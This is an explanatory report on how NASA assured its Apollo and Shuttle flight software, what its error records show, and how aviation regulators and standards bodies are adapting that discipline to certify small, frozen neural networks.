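# Whether Shuttle-style software assurance can be reproduced for machine-learned systems

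## How NASA assured flight software, and how learned software differs

Software assurance means establishing, before people depend on a program, that it does what they need and that its faults will not hurt them. Engineers often cite NASA's flight software for the Apollo Moon landings and the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, as proof that this is possible. Makers of aircraft, cars and other products now want to rely on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers disagree about how much of NASA's method would work for these components. Some expect it to work for small neural networks, and some would use conventional software to guard against the learned part's errors. Others would rely on a long record of safe operation, and some think the comparison fails altogether.

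### The two flight programs

Apollo's command module and lunar module each carried a guidance computer from MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory. Its software tracked the spacecraft's position, calculated a path to the destination and steered along it by sending commands to the engines. *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Johnson and Giller, 1971) gives the computer's fixed memory as 36,864 words of 15 bits each, with another 2,048 words that the program could overwrite in flight. The Apollo 8 program left only 15 of the overwritable words unused. The fixed memory was woven from wire, which the engineers called a rope, and nobody could change it after it was made. MIT therefore had to test each program and release it for manufacture three to four months before launch.

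The Shuttle's primary flight software throttled the main engines, fired the jets that turned the vehicle, supplied the guidance for landing and processed commands from the astronauts' hand controllers. IBM's Federal Systems Division wrote and maintained it under contract. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) puts it at about 420,000 lines of code, with another 1.4 million lines on the ground to build, test and simulate it. Four computers ran identical copies in step. A fifth held a smaller backup program that Rockwell wrote separately. Jenkins, in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle*, explains that NASA wanted a separate program because it feared a latent error, a fault in released software that nobody has yet discovered, and four copies of one program share all of its faults.

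### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to judge whether an output is right. Validation is checking that the specification describes what users need. IBM used "error-free" to mean that software conformed completely to its requirements, according to Spector and Gifford's 1984 interview with the company's managers, *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*.

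A program can be error-free in that sense and still fail in flight. In 1992, a rendezvous calculation failed to produce an answer while the Shuttle Endeavour was on its way to meet an Intelsat satellite. IBM had coded the calculation as the requirements specified, and it had passed every preflight test. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) attributes the failure to the numerical precision set by those requirements. IBM tried to catch such problems by testing the software twice, once against the letter of the requirements and once in simulated flights to see whether it could fly the vehicle. NASA then spent six to nine months on its own verification and validation before each launch of a new version.

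None of this was formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated range. In 1984 IBM had only begun to look at proof techniques, and the manager in charge thought the Shuttle software was too large and complex to try them on.

### The ingredients

Shuttle-style assurance here means the combination of written requirements, tracing, inspection, layered testing, independent checking, release control and error analysis that NASA and its contractors developed for the Shuttle's flight software. They had a small codebase, ample funding and stable teams.

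Agreed requirements came first. NASA gave IBM specifications at three levels of detail, and the most detailed level filled about 20 volumes and in places dictated the algorithm. *They Write the Right Stuff*, Fishman's mid-1990s magazine portrait of the team, counts 30 volumes and 40,000 pages, and reports that the specifications for a single 6,366-line change, which let the Shuttle use satellite navigation, ran to 2,500 pages. NASA kept changing the requirements, although people sometimes call them fixed, and Jenkins reports 17 interim releases before the first flight, several of them to absorb the changes. Once the programme had matured, it held to the rule that no programmer touched the code until both sides had agreed the change on paper.

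The Shuttle's code was small because its computers had little memory. Main memory held 106,000 words and the full program needed about 500,000, so IBM split the program into eight loads and brought each one into memory for the flight phase or job that needed it. But Carlow's *Architecture of the Space Shuttle Primary Avionics Software System* describes earlier flight programs less than a tenth of the size and calls the Shuttle's by far the most complex yet.

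Engineers inspected the software before testing it, reading designs and code to find faults. One manager told Spector and Gifford that in the groups that checked guidance and navigation, reading the code turned up more than half of the reported faults and cost much less than running test cases. He called inspections painful and expensive, but wished the company had done them as rigorously from the start.

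NASA's flight software went through several layers of simulation. Apollo programs had six levels of testing, from single equations to whole missions on the expected trajectory. For the Shuttle, IBM connected real flight computers to mainframes that simulated the vehicle and its surroundings, so an engineer could halt a simulated ascent, make an engine fail and see how the guidance responded. A NASA laboratory then tested the software with the vehicle's other hardware. Astronauts also used the software in a training cockpit, where instructors created emergencies that nobody at IBM had anticipated.

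IBM set up an independent verification group, almost as large as the development group and under a different senior manager, and told it to assume that nobody had tested the software. By 1984 one man was in charge of both groups, so the separation was not absolute. An outside contractor, Intermetrics, also checked the software for the most critical phases of flight, though the National Research Council objected that the Shuttle programme set the contractor's budget and directed its work.

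Controlled releases depended on configuration control, a set of rules under which engineers identify and freeze every version and change it only by approved steps. A NASA board ruled on each change, and a major new version came out about once a year. The National Research Council describes a separate build group that made sure only approved modules went into that version. Verification developed to suit this release schedule, and United Space Alliance (2001), a later contractor for the software, described its verification processes as specialised for relatively small changes.

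For each error, engineers removed the fault, identified its root cause, corrected the weakness in the process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. Fishman describes a robot arm that stopped moving during crew training because of a rounding error. The team searched for the same kind of calculation and found it in eight more places. Seven were harmless, but one was in the routine that pointed the main antenna.

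This work required money and long-serving staff. In the mid-1990s, about 260 people worked on the software at a cost of about $35 million a year. Many had been on the project for years, although its own retrospective, *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, reports workforce instability that was worst between 1993 and 1998. *Space Shuttle Software Development and Certification*, which Orr and Henderson (2000) wrote from inside the project, lists the basic elements as rigorous processes, trusted tools, quantitative process management, and the elimination and prevention of defects. The list includes neither money nor staff retention, perhaps because engineers explaining their own success take their budget for granted.

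### Traceability

Traceability means documenting the links, in both directions, between each requirement, the code that meets it and the test that checks it. In an invented example, requirement 114 states that the software shall read cabin pressure once a second and turn on a warning light after three consecutive readings below 60 kilopascals. A few lines of code meet this requirement by adding one to a counter at each low reading, resetting it to zero at each normal reading, and turning on the light when it reaches three. A comment above those lines cites requirement 114.

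Test 114 feeds in two low readings, a normal one and two more low ones, and the light must stay off. After a third consecutive low reading, the light must come on. If the programmer forgot to reset the counter after the normal reading, the light comes on at the fourth reading and the test fails.

The link is equally useful for tracing code back to requirements. An engineer who finds the number three in the code can look up why it is three, and code that no requirement calls for is easy to spot. When Spector and Gifford asked whether they could point to any requirement on any page and see how IBM had checked it, the manager said yes, and that he would show them the test specification, procedures, cases and reports. For each new version, an analyst also had to match every code change to a document that authorised it.

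Two more terms come from outside NASA. The design assurance level is aviation's grade of required rigour, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Regulators expect more evidence for higher grades. The Shuttle programme's own scale graded errors instead, from severity 1, which could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, down to trivial slips in documentation. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system should work. For a camera-based landing aid, the conditions might be daylight, clear air and a list of runways, and the maker does not promise that it will work outside them.

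### How training produces a program

Some of the Shuttle software's behaviour already depended on stored numbers rather than code. For a typical flight, IBM changed 800 to 1,000 of these numbers, which could include the coefficients of the flight-control formulas for the ascent, and left most of the code alone. By 1984 one manager described the company as "more or less going out of the business of verifying code" and into that of checking constants. Still, those numbers had meanings an engineer could state, such as the lift-off weight or the atmospheric conditions on launch day. In a learned component, nearly all of the behaviour depends on stored numbers that no engineer chose.

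Suppose a manufacturer wants a component that uses a picture from an aircraft's camera to work out how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line. Engineers first collect thousands of pictures, each with the true distance that instruments measured at the time. Then they lay out a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. It multiplies the picture's brightness values by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and replaces any negative sum with zero. It repeats these steps on the results, layer after layer, until it produces one number. The weights are random at the start, so the first answers are useless.

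The engineers also choose a loss, a measure of how wrong the network is. Write *xᵢ* for the pictures, *yᵢ* for the true distances, *w* for all the weights together and *f(xᵢ; w)* for the network's answer. A common loss over *n* pictures is the average squared error:

*L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²*

Training makes this number smaller. A program calculates the gradient ∇*L(w)*, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step the other way:

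*w ← w − η ∇L(w)*

Here *η* sets the step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of pictures each time. When the engineers are satisfied, they stop and save the weights. From then on the network is a fixed function from pictures to distances, so the same picture gives the same answer, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Engineers can document the training program they wrote, the data they gathered and the loss they chose, but nobody wrote the weights. The loss in this example measures average error over the pictures the engineers collected, whereas requirement 114 applies to every reading the sensor will give. A single weight usually affects many answers, so the network has no obvious place for a comment that cites a requirement.

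The runway network does one task, and its error can be measured with an instrument. It might have between a few thousand and a few million weights. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a large model that people use for many tasks nobody listed in advance. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks that a program or a person can score. It commonly has billions of weights or more. Its input can be almost any text, and its output may be an essay, a computer program or a series of actions on somebody's computer. Often there is no agreed definition of a right answer. Many services also choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers even though the weights are fixed. A method that works on the runway network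 may therefore not help with the chatbot.

The table pairs each ingredient with the nearest thing that developers of learned systems have.

| Shuttle ingredient | Nearest counterpart in machine learning | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed requirements | Training data, loss and written descriptions of wanted behaviour | Can a learned system have a specification? |
| Small code | Number of weights | How large a network can anyone verify by proof? |
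| Inspection before testing | Review of data and training code; study of the network's internals | Can a reader find faults in weights? |
| Layered simulation | Test data kept out of training; benchmarks; simulators | Can testing show that failures are rare enough? |
| Independent checking | Outside evaluators | Do they have enough access and freedom? |
| Controlled releases | Saved, numbered sets of weights | Can developers freeze a model and keep later changes small? |
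| Analysis of every error | Failure reports and retraining | Can engineers trace an error to its cause and stop it recurring? |
| Money | Budgets for training and evaluation | Who would pay for the same care? |
| Stable teams | Staff who work on successive models | Do they stay long enough to learn from old errors? |

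## How reliable the Shuttle software was, and why

The best-known figures for the Shuttle software's reliability come from Fishman, who reported in 1996 that the last three versions had one error each and the last eleven had 17 in total. These figures still circulate, and BugSplat's *Why NASA Code Almost Never Crashes*, a software vendor's blog post, uses some of them as a heading. They count only the errors found by the time Fishman wrote, and there had been the least time to find errors in the newest versions. Engineers from the programme have since published fuller data that include many more software errors.

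### Errors found and errors flown

In *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015), James Orr searched the records for faults that could have killed a crew. Orr, who also co-wrote Orr and Henderson, had tested the software before its first flight in April 1981. By that flight, the team had recorded 2,764 errors in 16 major releases already delivered to NASA's laboratories, the crew trainers and the launch site.

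Nobody graded every error for severity in those years, so Orr estimated how many were dangerous. A 1986 analysis had classed about one in 50 of the later errors in the ascent and entry software as a threat to the crew. Orr applied that ratio to all 2,764 errors and got about 55. This estimate may be too high because some of the errors were in other parts of the software, or too low because, Orr thinks, early releases had a larger share of dangerous errors than later ones.

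When the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, for reasons unrelated to software, the Shuttle's software still contained more than 300 latent errors, which engineers found over the next 25 years. Orr's counts, sorted below by date of discovery, show that few were dangerous. After the first row, the table covers only errors in software that had flown or had reached the launch pad with a crew aboard.

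| When engineers found the errors | Crew-threatening errors |
|---|---|
| Before the first flight | About 55 (estimate) |
| April 1981 to January 1986 | 2 |
| January 1986 to September 1988, when no Shuttle flew | 5 |
| After flights resumed with STS-26 in September 1988 | None |

One of the two early errors locked up all four primary computers in a training simulator in 1981, and the other delayed a launch in 1984. NASA and its contractors found the next five while searching the whole program before flying again. (Orr misdates the launch of STS-26 as 1998.)

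One of those five had been in the software since the first flight, but it would have mattered only if a main engine failed within 40 milliseconds of the boosters igniting. A variable that held the number of working engines started at zero instead of three, so the software would not have detected the loss and raised the thrust of the other two. Orr puts the chance of this at around 1 in 100,000. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, a NASA subcontractor, found the error by reading the code. Another of the five would have mattered only if a second engine failed during a particular 1.5 seconds of an emergency. The steering jets would then have fired without propellant, and switching to the backup software would not have helped.

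Sources differ slightly on the number of severity 1 errors. Orr lists 17 that engineers reported in released code from 1981 onwards, some of which dated from before the first flight. Crews flew with six, three were in parts of the flown software that never ran, one was aboard for an aborted launch, and engineers fixed the other seven before any flight. The National Research Council's 1993 committee, using a decade of records, counted 16, with eight in software that flew. The two accounts also disagree about whether the Shuttle flew with one error, in which the primary software passed four guidance numbers to the backup in the wrong order. The committee wrote that it did, and Orr writes that engineers caught the error before flight.

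The sources agree that no crew encountered a severity 1 error in flight. The committee reported twelve less severe ones, three of which threatened the mission. This is compatible with United Space Alliance's 2001 claim that no error had caused a mission to miss an objective, since a mission can be threatened and still meet all its objectives.

This record is very good, but partly because of where the errors were. Fifteen of Orr's 17 errors affected only the ascent, and nearly all of those that flew could do harm only if some piece of equipment failed. Such failures were rare, so real flights did little to test the emergency code.

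NASA also flew with errors it knew about. For one mission in 1992 it had 50 waivers in force, each a formal decision to accept a known condition. Three covered potentially fatal errors, which NASA accepted because normal procedures ruled out the circumstances that would trigger them or because more equipment would have to fail than the Shuttle's designers had allowed for.

### Modelled risk

Orr also reports estimates from NASA's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the chances of many separate failures into an overall chance of losing the vehicle and crew. For the first flight, analysts estimated a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would cause a catastrophe on ascent and the ejection seats would then fail to save the crew. For STS-133, in 2011, they estimated a 1 in 4,400 chance of a catastrophic software error on ascent. The later Shuttles had no ejection seats, so the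 two figures measure slightly different risks.

The analysts' estimate of the total risk also fell, from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90. Software made up about 2 per cent of the total at both dates, so by these estimates its risk fell by about the same proportion as the rest of the vehicle's.

These numbers come from a model, and the flight record is too short to check them. Software never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights, but even if the risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of such a record would have been about one in four (0.99^135). The record is therefore not enough to distinguish a risk of 1 in 600 from one of 1 in 4,400.

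### Changing requirements

The programme's records show that the requirements were far from fixed. Simmons, Marchbanks and Quick examined the project's files for NASA at Texas A&M University and found 5,331 change requests, which are formal proposals to add to the software or simplify it (*The Analysis of the Statistical and Historical Information Gathered During the Development*, 1982). They also found 14,156 discrepancy reports, which people filed between June 1975 and December 1981 when the software seemed to malfunction. Many of those reports led to no change in the code, which helps to explain why they far outnumber Orr's 2,764 errors.

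The figure counts requests rather than approved changes, and NASA could tell the researchers little about what many of the entries meant. Still, thousands of proposals suggest that the specification was not fixed. An IBM manager told Spector and Gifford that the requirements "were constantly changing" in the years before the first flight. The changes also kept testers busy for a long time. Simmons and colleagues found that the hours IBM billed for verification correlated with the number of change requests from eight to twelve months earlier.

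Programmers kept changing the software after the Shuttle entered service. The National Research Council lists 14 releases from 1983 to 1991, for purposes such as meeting satellites in orbit, controlling a redesigned main engine and letting the crew bail out. The smallest changed 1,100 lines and the largest 32,000. Together they changed about 151,800 lines in a program of some 400,000, though that total will include some lines more than once. A typical release changed about 2 per cent of the program.

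NASA's requirements were therefore controlled rather than fixed, and most of the program stayed as it was from one release to the next.

### Two outside reviews

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also objected to the argument that a risk must be acceptable because earlier flights had taken it and survived.

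Feynman judged the checking of the software to be of the highest quality, and saw none of the slipping standards he had found in the work on the boosters and main engines. He liked the verification group's adversarial attitude, like that of a customer testing a delivered product, and how seriously the programme took any error the group found. He wrote that the group had found such errors only about six times, but he must have meant a narrow class of errors, given the numbers Orr has since published.

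Some managers wanted to cut back the expensive tests because the software had been flying for years. Feynman warned NASA against this, because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. To save money, he said, NASA should make fewer changes and test each one as thoroughly as before.

Six years later NASA planned a similar cut. In 1988, under pressure from outside reviewers and Congress, it had hired Intermetrics to check the software independently of IBM. It then reduced that team from 40 people to 24 and proposed to end the work, which would have saved $3.2 million of the roughly $100 million a year that NASA spent on developing and assuring the software. NASA asked a National Research Council committee, led by the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, for advice. The committee concluded that the process would not be adequate without the outside check,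 and NASA kept it.

In her foreword to the National Research Council's final report, Leveson calls the software and the procedures behind it "in the main, excellent". But the committee makes specific criticisms, and several concern the parts of the programme that its admirers praise most.

Inspections came first, with IBM's inspectors comparing one description of the software with another, such as the code with the design. They rarely asked whether the requirement was right for the vehicle, and they did not look far into software that another company had written. The committee could not find anyone who analysed the system as a whole before programmers started work. It blamed this gap for the rendezvous failure on Endeavour in 1992, when the crew could complete the rendezvous only because controllers sent up a suitable value. The organisations involved blamed one another afterwards.

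The inspectors also paid little attention to equipment failures, crew mistakes and other unusual conditions. The committee cited a study for NASA in which Herbert Hecht examined error reports from two releases. He found that rare conditions were the leading cause of problems that surfaced late in testing. He thought that handling these conditions better earlier on could have prevented more than half of all the failures and more than two-thirds of the most severe ones.

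Independent checking also had limits. After an earlier error in arithmetic precision, NASA asked its contractors to look for similar ones. Intermetrics built a tool that found more than 3,400 places where the primary software mixed numbers of different precision. To save money, the programme then studied in detail only the functions it considered critical to safety, which did not include the rendezvous calculation that later failed on Endeavour. The committee thought Intermetrics might well have found the error if NASA had let it finish.

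Even traceability had a gap, because nobody had traced the hazards of the whole vehicle to the software requirements that were supposed to control them. A reviewer could therefore confirm that a line of code met its requirement without learning which accident it was there to prevent. NASA had also left a guideline on software safety in draft for four years. The committee saw a return of the belief that a programme can relax its safety work once the vehicle is in regular use, a belief that had contributed to the Challenger accident.

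### Separating the causes

In *The Legacy of Space Shuttle Flight Software*, the programme's own engineers attribute what they call one of the industry's lowest defect rates to continuous process improvement and the elimination of defects (Hickey, Klausman and colleagues, 2011). Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) studied the independent checking over many releases and reaffirm its value. Both may be right, but NASA had only one program of this kind, and most of the factors that might explain its reliability were present at once. No second team wrote the same software without inspections, or with half the budget, to show how much difference each factor made.

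Rockwell's backup software is the closest thing to a second attempt at the Shuttle's flight software, but it had only about 90,000 lines and did less than the primary software. No crew ever had to switch to it, so it cannot explain the flight record. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how the first launch attempt stopped about 20 minutes before liftoff because the backup computer could not start up properly alongside the four primary ones.

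Comparing the Shuttle software with itself over time is more promising, but the fall in dangerous errors does not by itself prove that the process improved, because several things changed over the same period. After Challenger, engineers audited the software for faults like those they had already found, NASA changed some requirements, and testers tried more unusual scenarios. New flight computers later eased the shortage of simulator time. Software also loses errors as people find and remove them, even if their methods never improve.

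New code is a fairer test, because nobody has had years to clean it up. The releases of 1983 to 1985 changed 63,500 lines and introduced two of the crew-threatening errors that flew. At the same rate, the releases of 1987 to 1991, which changed 88,300 lines, would have introduced about three more. Orr knows of none from those releases that flew, even though the last two were by far the largest. This suggests that the team had begun to make fewer dangerous errors or to catch more of them before flight, though with numbers this small it could also be luck.

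Orr's list includes some errors that got through when the team skipped a step. In 1982 programmers turned a fixed acceleration limit into a number that engineers could set for each mission. The change looked so simple that the team inspected the code but ran no tests before releasing it. The limit should have been 0.05 g, which is 1.61 feet per second squared. Somebody supplied 1.61, and the software treated it as 1.61 g. In one kind of emergency, the steering jets would have had no propellant. A crew in the training simulator exposed the mistake before any flight. The case shows that inspection could miss an elementary mistake, but we cannot measure the value of testing from it because Orr does not report how many other untested changes were harmless.

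The evidence for having several layers of checks is better. Of Orr's 17 errors, the software team found ten, the training simulator exposed four, NASA's integration laboratory found two and McDonnell Douglas found one. Running the software revealed ten of the 17, and analysing it without running it revealed the other seven. A later check might have caught some of the errors that an earlier one found, but no single method found them all.

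Some of the other ingredients look less essential, because the programme did without them for a time. Its requirements kept changing, and Orr knows of no crew-threatening error that flew, even during the staffing troubles of 1993 to 1998. Stable teams may still matter, because the written procedures may have made up for the newcomers' inexperience, and the people who wrote those procedures had learned from years of earlier mistakes.

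Better records would have narrowed the possibilities. Simmons and colleagues wanted to apply statistical models of reliability to the Shuttle's test results, but the programme had kept only the tests that failed, and the models also need the tests that passed. Anyone who adopts only some of NASA's ingredients therefore cannot cite the Shuttle as evidence that those will be enough.

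## The view that the discipline carries over to small, fixed networks

Aviation regulators have their own discipline for ordinary software, which they can justify without the Shuttle's record. Its central document is DO-178C, a standard accepted by both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its European counterpart, EASA. Developers must meet a list of objectives, which becomes more demanding as the design assurance level rises, and document how they met them. Many regulators and standards writers think most of this discipline can carry over to learned components if developers keep the network small, train it on the ground, freeze it before it flies, and examine the data and training as strictly as they used to examine code.

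Once training stops, a network's weights are constants. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace telling an industry panel, "Same input, same output every time." Engineers can therefore number, test and install a frozen network and keep it under configuration control, as they do with other software. IBM's Shuttle team had also come to check stored numbers more than code.

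Engineers can't check a network by reading it against its requirements, because nobody can trace a weight to the requirement it serves. But its faults have causes in human work, such as missing pictures, wrong labels, a badly chosen loss or a careless conversion to the flight computer, and other people can review that work. A narrow task makes the review easier, because engineers can describe the whole range of inputs and collect data from all of it, and may be able to prove some properties mathematically. Developers can keep the learned part narrow even in an ambitious aircraft. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation told the same panel that only three functions in his company's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness.

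EASA calls this approach learning assurance. It means planned and systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting component should meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and handle inputs that were not in its training data.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements for the whole system to the requirements for each part, and then to the code. The right side runs up through tests of each part, then the parts together, then the system, each against the requirements at the same height on the left. In 2020, a joint project between EASA and the company Daedalean adapted this to neural networks by adding another V for data and training, making a W. The steps below follow *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning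 Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and Collins.

Engineers first decide what the learned component must do, under what conditions, and how often it may fail. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. A network checks each camera image for the sign, and ordinary software raises the alert if the network detects one in enough of 12 successive images.

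The safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor because the pilots should see the sign anyway. Guidance allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours. The analysts divide this allowance among the possible causes and assume two signs on an average flight, which limits the learned component to 2 missed signs in 10,000.

The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, and the system must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot needs to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves the network about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise the sign.

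Pai then derives a limit on how often the network may miss the sign in a single picture. To see how such a calculation can work, suppose the software needs to find the sign in at least seven of the 12 pictures, so that the alert fails if the network misses six or more. If it misses each one independently with probability *q*, the chance of no alert is:

*P = Σₖ₌₆¹² C(12, k) qᵏ (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ*

Here *C(12, k)* is the number of ways to choose which *k* pictures the network misses. *P* is about 1.6 in 10,000 when *q* is 8 per cent, which is within the limit, but rises to about 5.4 in 10,000 when *q* is 10 per cent, which exceeds the limit. The engineers could therefore require the network to miss the sign in no more than 8 per cent of pictures.

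The assumption of independence is optimistic, because successive pictures look alike and a network that misses the sign in one is likely to miss it in the next. Still, the calculation links a number that testers can measure to a hazard for the aircraft. The National Research Council found no such link between the Shuttle's hazards and its software requirements.

This step produces a set of requirements and a description of the operational design domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, applied a systematic method to a collision-avoidance network and obtained a more detailed description of that domain than others had produced for the same use.

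**Data requirements.** Engineers then specify the data, including how complete and accurate they must be and how carefully people must label them. They divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set held back for the final check. For the sign detector, the pictures would need to cover the weather, light and viewing angles in which the aircraft will operate. Durand said that proving the training data represent all these conditions is hard but "manageable with rigor and documentation". The evidence is a record of where the data came from, how people prepared and labelled them, and which checks the data passed.

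**Training.** The developers record the network's layout, the software tools, the settings and the training runs, so that an auditor can trace a particular version back to its raw data. EASA requires them to prove the training tools reliable only if they want to use that reliability as evidence. It prefers that they rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on checking the frozen network.

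**Verification of the trained model.** The developers measure the network's performance on the test set. They also try noisy and slightly altered inputs, and conditions outside the normal range. Pai defines the failure probability that they would like to know:

*P(failure) = Σₓ 1(x) P(x)*

The sum runs over every possible input *x*. *P(x)* is how often that input occurs in service, and *1(x)* is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The network is deterministic, so only the inputs it receives are random. A frozen network can therefore become less reliable if its owner moves the aircraft to a foggier airport.

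Nobody can calculate the sum, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible picture. EASA instead asks for a quantified bound on how far performance could fall on new inputs. Testers of ordinary software usually record how much of the code their tests have run, but that measure does not help here, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree and a single picture can give 100 per cent coverage. This step produces the test results, the bounds and the analysis that supports them.

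Developers train a network on powerful computers, with tools that are often unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert it to run on a smaller flight computer. Small differences in arithmetic can change the network's outputs. EASA wants a record of every transformation and evidence that none made the network's behaviour worse. After the conversion, the existing standards apply to the software and hardware that run the network.

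Engineers test the installed component against its own requirements and then test the whole system. Checking the software and hardware separately cannot establish that the flight version matches the trained one, so engineers must compare the two versions after integration. If the hardware or development environment later changes, they must work out which earlier checks to repeat.

The FAA worked with Daedalean on a camera system that guides small aircraft to a runway as a backup to GPS and similar aids, partly to assess the W-shaped process on a real network. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system recognised runways in flight tests even when they had not been in its training data. This is encouraging, but it is evidence about only one network and does not show how much the process contributed.

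### The Recommended Cruise Level case

Collins Aerospace has taken a learned component through the FAA's procedure. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network to suggest the best cruising altitude, in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Ford told the panel that the company's aim was to test the path to certification, and that the capability itself was not new.

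The function is at level D, meaning a failure would have only a minor effect, because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins and the FAA chose it deliberately so that they could work out what evidence a neural network needs without putting a flight at much risk if they were wrong. The choice also fits the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety, in which the agency favours starting with low-risk functions and with models that do not keep learning in service.

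Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design, intended use and operating conditions. It also explained how the company had collected and prepared the data, which tools and settings it had used in training, and how the trained network had performed against its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

After more than a year of work, the FAA and Collins agreed on a means of compliance, the evidence that would satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. They recorded it in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle questions its standard guidance does not cover. The agreement applies to several Technical Standard Orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of aircraft equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

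The case shows that a regulator can agree on evidence for a neural network without new legislation or a finished standard, but it is unusually favourable. When a network replaces an algorithm, engineers can use the algorithm to compute the right answer for any input they choose, so they can test as widely as their computers allow. A network that recognises signs or runways has no such reference, so its developers depend on pictures that people have collected and labelled.

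### From level D to level C

Level D is also where DO-178C is easiest to satisfy, because only a limited subset of its objectives applies. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examines the standard's objectives for a learned component and concludes that a developer can meet all those that apply at level D, despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and ordinary software development.

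Level C adds objectives that are harder to meet. Programmers normally write code from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to leave them few choices. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a worked example at level C, treats the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. Testers run the network to check it against the higher-level requirements. The paper acknowledges that the loss of traceability affects some objectives, and it omits the usual coverage measurements because they would reveal little about a network.

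Treating the network as its own detailed design is a reasonable way to fit it into the standard, but it weakens some checks. Comparing the flight code with that design shows only that the conversion was accurate. Engineers must rely almost entirely on testing to tell whether the design is right, whereas the Shuttle's inspectors could also find faults by reading the code.

Regulators and standards writers recognise this and have set limits on their own approach. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the first aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. In slides shown to the FAA in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the committee restricts the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and do not adapt in service. Developers cannot use the standard for a component that the safety assessment puts above level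 C. The first issue also leaves out information security and human factors.

The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. At first, EASA too will accept only applications whose learned components are below level B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited experience in service and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. Researchers have mostly kept to similar limits. For example, a NASA report on the evidence needed to assure learned components concentrates on fixed networks trained offline on labelled data.

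A fault in the Shuttle's flight software could destroy the vehicle, so the software would be level A on aviation's scale. The standards writers offer a way to carry over much of the Shuttle's discipline, but only to components whose failure would do far less harm.

### Where the rules stand

ED-324/ARP6983 is late. SAE members' first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) also described it as a draft that month. EUROCAE does not expect to publish the accompanying worked examples until mid-2027.

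EASA has also been writing rules. Its latest final guidance, the second issue of its concept paper, came out in March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. On 10 November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety.

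The proposal is not yet law. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the framework "deliberately sets boundaries", including an initial cap on how critical an AI system may be and a ban on continuous learning in safety-related systems.

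On 3 June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper for a ten-week consultation, according to EASA (2026), a summary for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. EASA describes the draft as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that may operate with little or no human supervision. EASA is therefore starting to address more than small networks trained on labelled examples before the industry has a published standard for those networks.

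### Judging the process or the finished model

The FAA takes part in the committee's work but, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, has a serious objection to the draft standard, which it fears emphasises how developers build a model over how well the finished model performs. This account is second-hand, but it fits the agency's public statements. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

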